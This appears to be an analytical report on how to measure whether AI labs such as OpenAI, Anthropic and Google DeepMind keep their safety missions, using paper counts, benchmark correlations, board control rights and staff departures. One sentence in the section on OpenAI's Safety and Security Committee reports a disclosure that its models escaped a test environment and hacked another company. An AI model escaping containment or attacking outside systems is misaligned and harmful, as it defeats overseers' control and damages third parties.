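The narrow label also covers work that isn't specifically about preventing catastrophes. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 percent of Silva's safety papers. Only 28 papers were mainly about deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks or ways to control AI that its developers can't trust.

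Counting a lab's safety papers requires judging whether safety is central to each paper, which is difficult even with a fixed definition. Silva had a second model repeat part of the classification and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for the first step, which separated safety and ethics papers from everything else, but only 0.46 for judging whether the concern was central enough to keep the paper. The 0.46 probably understates the agreement, since kappa tends to be low when most items get the same label, and the models agreed 85 percent of the time.

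Some safety research also makes models more useful. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful. The largest group in their study, 31 of the 80 papers, was about improving human feedback. A stricter count that classed all 31 as capabilities research would leave 49 safety papers.

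In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used data to test such labels. They gave each of 26 chatbot models a single capabilities score based on its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

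| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Used in research on supervising AI that knows more than people do | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions about people | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text-based games | −50% |
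| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, the first three safety tests mostly measure general ability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capabilities gains as safety progress. They criticize Google DeepMind for reporting one bias test as a safety measure when its correlation with capabilities was 77 percent.

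When scores on a safety test correlate highly with general capability, a lab would probably improve on the test just by building a stronger model, so the improvement is weak evidence of any special commitment to safety. The property being tested can still be important, since people need truthful models. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed.

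The method tests benchmarks rather than individual papers. A paper might use TruthfulQA to evaluate a technique that makes a given model more honest without making it more capable, and that would be real safety research. But a researcher could use the correlations to flag doubtful papers, then calculate each lab's safety share with and without them. If Anthropic's share fell in both versions, the labeling of the doubtful papers would be unlikely to explain the decline.

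## Board composition and control rights

Managers decide what a lab publishes, how it divides its chips and when it releases a model. The board's membership and the distribution of *control rights* determine whether anyone with a duty to the mission can overrule them. Control rights are legal powers to appoint or remove directors, amend the charter, veto an action or obtain information. Board composition and control rights are separate indicators because people with quite different views could replace a board's members while its legal powers stay the same, or the same members could remain after losing most of those powers.

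### A coding scheme

A researcher can code control rights by asking five questions of a company's legal documents at each date:

| Question | What to record | Change that weakens the mission's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors? | How many seats each party fills | Seats pass to people with a financial stake |
| Who removes them? | Whether one party can do it alone | Investors or managers gain the power to remove mission-appointed directors |
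| Who can amend the charter? | The votes and consents required | The body responsible for the mission loses its say |
| Who can veto a release? | Which body, and on what grounds | The veto passes to managers |
| Who is told what? | What directors, regulators and the public learn, and when | Fewer people learn of problems, or they learn later |

Recording whether anyone has used each right also helps. To measure board composition, the researcher counts the directors who sit only on the mission body and notes their expertise and business interests.

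These indicators all measure power, which is only a proxy for conduct. A board that never vetoes anything may have had no reason to, or may be afraid to.

### November 2023

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the whole organization, including its for-profit arm. They chose their own successors, and investors couldn't remove them. On November 17 they used their most important right and fired Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and within a week Altman had his job back. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that all but one of the original directors departed and that Altman later regained his board seat.

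After the crisis, the nonprofit had the same legal rights but an almost entirely new board, so a researcher who tracked only legal rights would have recorded no change.

Neither indicator would have predicted Altman's reinstatement, because the people who reversed his firing held no control rights. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, credits Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce with reinstating him, and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its commitments. The episode is strong evidence that legal control gave the board less power than it appeared to. It is weaker evidence of drift, because inferring drift assumes that firing Altman would have served the mission, and the directors' public reason was about candor, not safety. Fried and Reiter think the attempt to remove him backfired, since some of the most safety-minded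 researchers eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

### What the 2025 memorandum preserved

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange and run separate charitable projects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured different terms. Not For Private Gain, the campaign against the restructuring, still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement on the first proposal (*Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*, 2025).

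The California Attorney General's memorandum is the main public record of those terms. The table codes OpenAI's rights at four dates.

| | Before November 2023 | After the crisis | After October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints directors | Nonprofit board chooses its own members and governs the company | No change | Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | No change |
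| Removes directors | Nonprofit board | No change | Foundation, though the memorandum doesn't call this power exclusive | No change |
| Amends the mission | Nonprofit board, under charity law | No change | Company needs the Foundation's written approval, and California gets notice | No change |
| Can stop a release | Nonprofit board, through its general control | The board, with a formal role for its Safety and Security Committee from September 2024 | The committee, which belongs to the Foundation | No change |
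| Special rights to information | None published | None published | Committee chair, California and the public | Also a second Foundation director, as an observer |
| Sits only on the nonprofit board | Not applicable, since one board governed everything | Not applicable | One director | Two of 11 |

OpenAI's business gained its own board in 2025, and that board could put other interests ahead of the mission. The memorandum contains several provisions meant to prevent this. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings and receives the information directors regularly get. The company also needs the Foundation's approval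 for a merger, a sale of material assets or any new class of stock whose holders could vote on directors.

California gets regular meetings with senior staff, and its right to 21 days' notice also covers a change of control and the loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The company must also publish a report on its mission every year. The public had no comparable right to information before 2025, so the restructuring strengthened oversight in this respect.

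The Foundation keeps most of its powers only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N, and its own board decides whether to give those up. OpenAI and the attorney general can end the memorandum by written agreement. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. Whether these rights last therefore depends on who sits on the Foundation's board and who serves as California's attorney general.

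### Who sits on OpenAI's boards

When the restructuring closed, the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and sat only on the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Both states required that, within a year, at least one more director sit only on the nonprofit's board.

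In July 2026, OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits only on the Foundation's board, has joined the Safety and Security Committee, and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

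*OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, counted 2 of the Foundation's 11 directors as sitting only on its board by October. If nobody else joined or left that summer, the share fell from 1 in 8 to 1 in 10 in July, then rose to 2 in 11 in September, a small improvement on the starting point. The site judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, which seems fair. If the Foundation had to decide whether to overrule the company, nine of its 11 directors might be reviewing a decision they had helped to make.

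The overlap has a benefit, because directors who attend both boards know what the company is doing, which part-time outsiders often struggle to find out. But these directors also owe duties to an organization with investors, and some have business ties to it. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs a company that is an OpenAI business partner. These ties don't show that anyone has favored profit, and a customer might well want a safer product. But because the company's board decides which directors count as independent, a researcher should record these ties as well as whether the board calls a director independent.

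### Whether the committee uses its veto

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that he said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said there had been no pushback.

The delays show that the committee does more than approve whatever reaches it. But they are hard to interpret because OpenAI's managers did not push back. The managers may have accepted the committee's authority, or the delays may have been so short and sensible that the managers would have agreed to them even without it. To tell, outsiders would need to know how long the delays lasted, what OpenAI lost by waiting, and whether a rival was about to release something.

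The committee's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets those words. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company, though it has hired people for grantmaking. The committee's veto is also of little use if it learns about a problem too late, and it is unclear whether the company told the committee about early warnings before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

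A researcher who relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could also miss the committee's power to halt a release. The framework was written before the restructuring and still didn't mention this power when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between two groups, each of which holds a single special share with no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds the Class T share, which lets it elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a company they own together. According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, that share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

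| Right | Position under the October 2026 filing |
|---|---|
| Appoint directors | The Trust elects a majority, and the founders' share normally decides the rest |
| Remove directors | The Trust can remove those it elects |
| Amend the charter | Founders cast 50.1 percent of general votes; employees vote on certain limited matters |
| Veto a release | The Trust has no separate veto and acts through the directors it chooses |
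| Receive information | The certificate in force shortly before the listing gave the Trust advance notice of certain actions; under Anthropic's safety framework it can also request outside review of Risk Reports |

The founders' share of votes and the Trust's share of board seats are fractions of different totals. On a seven-member board, the Trust would pick four directors and the founders would normally pick the other three. Public stockholders would pick none unless the founders could not agree, in which case the Class F votes would be cast the way Class A holders voted.

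New share sales can't dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), that share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. The Trust's share doesn't expire, so the Trust's relative power should grow as founders leave.

The Trust's other powers are modest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the filing gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Fried and Reiter, who read the certificate in force last spring, found that it gave the Trust five days' notice of certain major transactions but no veto over them or over a change to the company's public benefit. The OpenAI Foundation can veto both.

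One limit on the Trust's directors has since been removed. The certificate Fried and Reiter read allowed some decisions to require approval from either one investor-elected director or 61 percent of the board. The Trust's four seats out of seven were 57 percent of the board, so its directors couldn't pass those measures alone. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops examined a later version for *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), and the limit was no longer in it. That version still entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

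Anthropic's board composition indicates more independence than OpenAI's. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Fried and Reiter found that none of the directors the trustees had chosen was also a trustee. OpenAI's Foundation has stronger control rights but shares most of its directors with the company it oversees. Composition and control rights therefore rank the labs in opposite orders, and averaging the two indicators would hide this difference, which is the most useful thing they show.

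The trustees have also changed. Of the five who started in 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization, was on Lichtenberg's list in October 2026. Christiano, the AI safety researcher now on OpenAI's Foundation board, was also one of the original five. The other trustees listed in 2026 were a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a reasonable reading of the list, although trustees can take advice and their main job is choosing directors.

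### Who can end the Trust

Reports differ on who can overrule the Trust, partly because they cover different dates. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, describe a "kill switch" that let an undisclosed supermajority of investors amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's legal advisers had called it a failsafe that protects stockholders, and said the majority required would grow over time. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated reading of an earlier certificate, puts one threshold at 85 percent of voting power from late 2025, but that figure needs to be checked before it is treated as fact.

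In early October, loops found no clause in the current certificate that let stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. He inferred that any such override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

Mowshowitz read the full prospectus later that month and concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This is the best guide to control after the listing because it rests on the newest document. It is also consistent with the voting rules. Class A shareholders can never hold more than 49.9 percent of general votes, so outside investors couldn't assemble a supermajority of those votes without the founders. Employees receive a new Class E stock that votes only on limited matters.

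After the listing, the founders and employees can probably overrule the Trust together, and outside investors can't do it alone. Mowshowitz's list of main findings gives no voting threshold and doesn't distinguish overruling a decision from abolishing the Trust. Those details matter a lot, because a rule that requires nearly every employee's support would make the Trust hard to remove, while a simple majority would leave it dependent on the staff's goodwill.

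This arrangement would formalize something like the power that OpenAI's employees exercised informally in 2023. Whether it protects the mission depends on what employees want. Many join Anthropic because of its mission, but Fried and Reiter cite the concern that employees paid in shares will care more about profit.

### How quickly the Trust filled its seats

The Trust could at first elect one of five directors. It was to gain a second seat and then a third as Anthropic raised more money. The final step was due when Anthropic had raised $6 billion or in May 2027, whichever came first. Anthropic passed $6 billion no later than September 2025, when one funding round brought in $13 billion. Longterm Wiki dates the final step to November 2024.

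The board later grew to seven seats, four of which the Trust can fill. According to loops's list of who elected each director, the Trust's appointees first made up a majority of sitting directors in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That was at least seven months after the Trust gained the right to appoint a majority, or about 17 months after if Longterm Wiki's date is correct.

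The Trust lost its majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned. His seat was still vacant on October 7. The Trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors, and under the certificate the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust lacked a board majority for most of the period in which it could have had one.

Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as the Trust's choice and Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief, as the common stockholders' choice. loops has them the other way round, but worked out Liddell's place by elimination. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Trust may have chosen a majority of the board sooner, but only if Amodei, a co-founder, is counted as one of its choices.

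Slow appointments are weak evidence of drift, because good directors are hard to find, especially if they must be free of conflicts with a company that sells to almost every industry. But the delays show why the coding scheme should record whether the right to appoint directors has been used, as well as whether it exists. A researcher who coded only the legal right would have recorded a mission-appointed majority on Anthropic's board well before there was one.

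### A lab without a mission body

Google DeepMind's control rights are easy to code because no foundation or trust can appoint Alphabet's directors, veto a release or approve a change to the lab's mission. Alphabet's board can choose to protect the mission, but nobody with a special duty to the mission can force it to.

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic. If special control rights protect a mission, those two labs should sometimes make sacrifices that Google DeepMind would not. One rough test is to compare the clauses that let each lab relax its safeguards in response to rivals' actions. Google DeepMind's clause was the loosest, so governance structure may have affected the wording, but it didn't stop any of the three labs from adding such a clause.

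### Too little protection or too much power

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor, compares the three labs' structures with their conduct and concludes that the labs resolve tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal form. According to a summary of her report, Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, these structures can't withstand financial pressure, and preparing to go public makes the pressure worse.

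The competitor clauses support her conclusion, as does the failure of OpenAI's board in 2023. But three labs that react to one another are a poor sample for judging the effect of structure. Her conclusion must also account for costly decisions such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The refusal doesn't show that the Trust works, however, because founders with enough control could have refused without it.

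Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the narrower objection that Anthropic hadn't publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The prospectus partly answers this, since outside investors can no longer outvote the founders, but it doesn't show whether the Trust could do anything the founders and employees disliked.

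Fried and Reiter call directors like those at OpenAI's Foundation "agents without principals", because nobody they are meant to serve can replace them. It is also impossible to pay them for achieving a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Such directors may give in to investors, as most critics expect, but Fried and Reiter worry that they may also use their power so badly that they hurt both the investors and the mission.

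The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. This worked tolerably for about two decades. In 2021, the board announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, over Unilever's objections. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely, so the directors got the opposite of what they wanted.

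Fried and Reiter count OpenAI in 2023 as the second such failure. Their warning deserves attention, but it rests on two companies, and one of them, Ben & Jerry's, had 20 fairly quiet years before its failure. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the conflicts they describe. At an AI lab, an investors' kill switch would reduce the chance of a disaster like Unilever's, but by their own account it would also make directors more likely to do too little for the public.

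The two sides disagree less about OpenAI's near future than they seem to. Fried and Reiter doubt that its current directors will start another crisis. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would achieve less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Part of the company's value also flows to the Foundation, whose directors can spend it on causes they favor. Like Lévesque, Fried and Reiter are concerned that these directors may well be tempted to put profit or growth first.

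Defenders of mission structures can point to Kolter's testimony about delayed models, since a body with a duty to the mission acted and the company complied. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that Anthropic wanted to avoid being "railroaded" into launching a model it wasn't sure was safe, but this is weaker evidence because it describes an aim rather than a result.

The most persuasive case is probably OpenAI's restructuring. In 2024 OpenAI wanted to end its nonprofit's control, but in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Because OpenAI had started as a charity, the attorneys general had much more leverage than they would have had over an ordinary company. OpenAI could still seek investors' money, but its legal form limited what it could give up in return.

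### Research on legal form as protection

Like Cornforth, scholars of corporate governance mostly doubt that legal form alone can protect a mission. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal safeguards "amoral drift." CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argues that hybrids combining for-profit incentives with nonprofit oversight are structurally incoherent.

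These arguments are mainly theoretical, and the empirical evidence from other fields is mixed. Microlenders made larger loans on average after they became companies, while hospitals that became for-profit kept treating about the same share of poor patients. We can infer little from either result about a company with a mission body above it.

Denmark offers a closer parallel, since foundations there control large companies with outside investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the drug company. Fried and Reiter explain that this arrangement is fairly peaceful because most of the foundation's aims, such as funding medical research, require a steady supply of cash, so it wants the company to make money. Legal scholars they cite find that Novo Nordisk pursues profit much as its competitors do.

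OpenAI's Foundation has more to spend on grants when the company is richer. This creates a conflict when safety requires delaying a profitable model, and the more effective the grants are, the more the Foundation has to lose by using its veto. Anthropic's Trust does not have this conflict because its share pays nothing, but it also has no money of its own.

Enforcement is also weak. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the people their mission is supposed to benefit, so members of the public can't sue them for neglecting the mission. Stockholders might sue, but they are seldom harmed when a company puts profit first. Because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity, attorneys general can act if they have the staff and the will. Anthropic's Trust is not a charity, so it has no equivalent supervisor.

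## Safety staff departures and exit statements

OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave. Actual departures can also be evidence about whether a lab is keeping to its mission, because employees who leave have seen decisions that outsiders can't see and usually give up money by going. Researchers can study how many people leave and what they say when they go. It is best to measure these separately, because a lab could lose half its safety team without a public complaint, or lose one person who makes very serious accusations.

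### Why a departure might carry information

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) describes two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and push for improvement (voice). Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and speak up. A public exit can also work like voice, as when a researcher resigns with a warning.

Departures can cause decline as well as signal it. Hirschman argues that voice (objecting from within) suffers badly when the people who leave are the most valuable members or the ones who care most about quality. At a lab, the researchers who object most strongly to a rushed release may be the first to quit, and the people who remain will object less. A year with few objections after a wave of departures is therefore not necessarily a good sign.

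Loyalty can also delay an exit. Hirschman expected people to put off admitting doubts about something they had sacrificed a lot to join. He was writing about immigrants to the United States, but the idea plausibly applies to researchers who gave up other careers for a lab's mission. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023. Anyone who looked only at what OpenAI did in April would probably miss why he left.

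*Mission Attachment and Satisfaction as Factors in Employee Retention* (2003), by William Brown and Carlton Yoshioka, surveyed staff at a nonprofit youth and recreation organization. Employees who felt attached to the mission were more likely to intend to stay, but unhappiness about pay could outweigh that attachment. The survey measured intentions, which don't always match what people do.

Pay gives staff at AI labs a reason to stay. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the average cost to the company above $100,000 per employee per month. A typical safety researcher may take home much less than this average, but the figure suggests that many people who are disappointed with the mission will stay anyway, and that the number of departures understates discontent.

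### How to calculate attrition

The usual formula is:

Attrition rate = people who leave during a period ÷ average number employed during that period

An attrition rate based on average team size can mislead when a team is growing fast. Suppose a safety team starts the year with 100 people, loses 20 of them and hires 220. It ends with 300, so its average size is 200 and its attrition rate is 10 percent, even though 20 percent of the original team has left. A researcher should also calculate the share of people on the first date's roster who had left by the second date.

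Anthropic's growth could make its overall attrition rate look low even if many of its early employees were quitting. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the company's median employee had been there about nine months in November 2026. If he is right, half the staff had joined since about February and had had little time to leave.

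Either calculation needs several kinds of data:

- **A dated roster.** The researcher has to decide who counts as safety staff before looking at who left.
- **Arrivals and transfers.** A team that loses 14 people and hires 14 is as large as before, though less experienced. Someone who moves to another team may still do the same work.
- **The kind of departure.** A resignation and a firing can mean quite different things.
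- **A comparison group.** This could be other staff at the same lab, or safety staff elsewhere. If everyone is leaving at the same rate, safety is probably not the reason.

### Did half of OpenAI's safety staff leave?

The best-known count is Kokotajlo's, which *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported in August 2024. He estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at OpenAI were left, a loss of nearly half.

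Later retellings broadened the claim. In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. Kokotajlo had counted only people concerned with AGI, and Goldman noted that others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models.

Published names roughly support Kokotajlo's number. Goldman names ten people who had left in addition to Kokotajlo, and an earlier Fortune report (2024) adds William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, for a total of 13. But Goldman's article doesn't list the 30 people Kokotajlo started from, so outsiders can't check whether he counted the same departures or left out colleagues who had stayed. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information, so at least one of the 13 didn't resign.

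Whether 14 departures is unusual depends on how long they took and how many people normally leave. Suppose they took 18 months, at a lab that normally loses 20 percent of its staff a year. Each person's chance of staying for 18 months is 0.8 to the power of 1.5, or about 0.716, so the chance of leaving is about 0.284. In a team of 30, one would expect 8 or 9 people to leave (30 × 0.284 = 8.5). The chance of losing 14 or more is the sum of the binomial probabilities from 14 to 30:

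P(14 or more) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.284ᵏ × 0.716³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.026

Ordinary turnover would therefore produce a loss this large only about 3 percent of the time. But Kokotajlo described an exodus during 2024, so the real period was closer to eight months. The result also depends heavily on the normal turnover rate.

| Period | Normal yearly loss | Expected to leave, of 30 | Chance that 14 or more leave |
|---|---|---|---|
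| 18 months | 20% | 8.5 | About 3% |
| 18 months | 30% | 12.4 | About 34% |
| 8 months | 20% | 4.1 | About 1 in 67,000 |
| 8 months | 30% | 6.3 | About 1 in 600 |

Losing 14 people over 18 months would be unremarkable at a lab where 30 percent normally leave each year, but losing them over eight months would be very unlikely even at that rate.

These odds are too extreme to take literally, because the calculation assumes that people decide to leave independently. Colleagues often leave together, for instance after their manager quits or when a rival recruits several of them. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up", but the team's two leaders had resigned in May and OpenAI had then disbanded it. People also noticed this team because so many had left, and about one in 50 ordinary teams would lose this many people by chance over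 18 months.

Even so, something other than ordinary turnover very probably contributed to the departures. The count doesn't show what that was, or how much safety work OpenAI did afterwards. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, and Goldman's figures leave out any safety researchers it hired. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

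OpenAI didn't dispute the number in its reply to Goldman. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate.

### Newer figures

Olson's 2026 headcount put OpenAI's safety staff at around 200. It used a different definition from Kokotajlo's, probably a much broader one, so it can't show whether OpenAI replaced the people it lost in 2024.

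Most retention figures cover whole companies. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, estimated how many recruits each lab still employed after two years.

| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |

The yearly figures assume a constant rate of loss. They make 20 percent look like a reasonable estimate of OpenAI's normal rate, which strengthens the case that its safety team's losses in 2024 were unusual. The gap between the labs is weaker evidence about their missions, since most of these employees didn't work on safety and may have left for better pay. The estimates also predate Anthropic's recent hiring.

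### What people gave as their reasons

A researcher can code each exit statement by the reason given for leaving: neglect of safety, refused resources, blocked research, disagreement over products, or no reason given. Recording whether the person described a change at the lab also helps, because drift is a change over time.

Goldman interviewed Kokotajlo four months after he left. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports the statement by Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The other six people in the table gave their reasons in posts on X, an online essay, an open letter and, in Zoë Hitzig's case, the *New York Times*.

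| Person and date | Position | In their own words | Reason | A change at the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | OpenAI, governance research | People focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized"; a "chilling effect" on publishing about risk | Safety neglected; research blocked | Yes, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022" |
| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | OpenAI, chief scientist | Confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" | None | No |
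| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI, co-leader of Superalignment | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products"; his team was "struggling for compute" | Safety neglected; resources refused | Yes |
| John Schulman, August 2024 | OpenAI, co-founder | Not leaving "due to lack of support for alignment research" | None | No |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | OpenAI, head of AGI Readiness | "Hard for me to publish on all the topics" he cared about | Research blocked, in a mild form | Partly, as OpenAI's higher profile brought more review |
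| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic, safeguards research | "How hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" | Unclear; closest to safety neglected | No, he described his whole time there |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | OpenAI, researcher | OpenAI had "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer" | Disagreement over products, chiefly advertising | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic, model training | "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Safety neglected | No |

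Exit statements by OpenAI staff are stronger evidence of drift than those by Anthropic staff. Kokotajlo compared OpenAI with a plan he dated to 2022, and Leike and Hitzig also said its priorities had changed. Sharma and Coxon made serious criticisms of Anthropic, but neither clearly said the company had once behaved better.

Coxon's case shows why the last column is needed. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that this is Anthropic's founding argument, so Coxon was rejecting the plan itself. He also told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what pressure might lead it to do later. His account is slight evidence against drift at Anthropic.

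He had little time to observe any change, though. By his own account, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he arrived after the company had weakened its promise to pause.

Eight well-known cases can't show how common each reason for leaving is. Journalists mostly cover people who are senior or angry, and the eight include no one from Google DeepMind. According to Axios, researchers from Google in particular have resigned over safety. The most famous is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who left in 2023. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly". Coding his departure only by his warning would misrepresent his view of Google.

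Coding the statements takes some judgment. Two careful readers could easily disagree about how to code Sharma's letter, which was also about a wider set of crises in the world. It would be sensible for two people to code each statement separately and report how often they agreed.

Specific claims are more useful than general ones because other evidence can confirm them. Leike's complaint about compute fits Fortune's earlier report that his team never got the resources OpenAI had promised. His complaint about products fits another Fortune report that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch, in the same week he resigned. Both reports rely on unnamed insiders, some of whom may share his views, but OpenAI could have corrected either report with a date or a number.

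### Who speaks and who stays silent

Until May 2024, silence from OpenAI's former employees was very weak evidence that they had no concerns about the company. That month, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, or shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman then said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and the company released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

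Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Former employees of any lab usually still have to keep its secrets, so they may be free to say that testing was inadequate but not to describe the tests.

Sutskever's warm farewell is hard to interpret. He had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, and he left a few days before OpenAI's non-disparagement terms became public. He may have changed his mind or had good reasons to be polite. Schulman's statement is more persuasive, because he left after OpenAI had dropped the terms and went to Anthropic, a competitor. People testifying under oath have less room to be tactful than either man had.

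Discontented people also have more reason to speak. Suppose 20 people leave a lab, 5 of them over safety. If 4 of those 5 make a public statement and 3 of the other 15 do, critics are 25 percent of the departures but 57 percent of the speakers. Now suppose non-disparagement terms keep 3 of the 4 critics from speaking. Critics are then 1 of 4 speakers, or 25 percent, the same as their share of the departures. When the lab lifts the terms, the critical share of statements more than doubles, although nobody's opinion has changed. A rise after May 2024 in criticism from former OpenAI staff could partly have the same cause.

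### What leaving costs

A warning is more credible if the person gave something up to make it. Coxon quit two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company could also have cost him money. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he was leaving the industry, which suggests he did not quit for a rival's offer.

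Giving something up to leave is evidence that an employee is sincere, but not that their statement is accurate. Coxon could sincerely misjudge a company he had known for four months. Nor does giving up less show that a statement is inaccurate. Axios notes that earlier safety leavers had worked for years and presumably left after their stock vested, so they had seen more than Coxon even though they gave up less.

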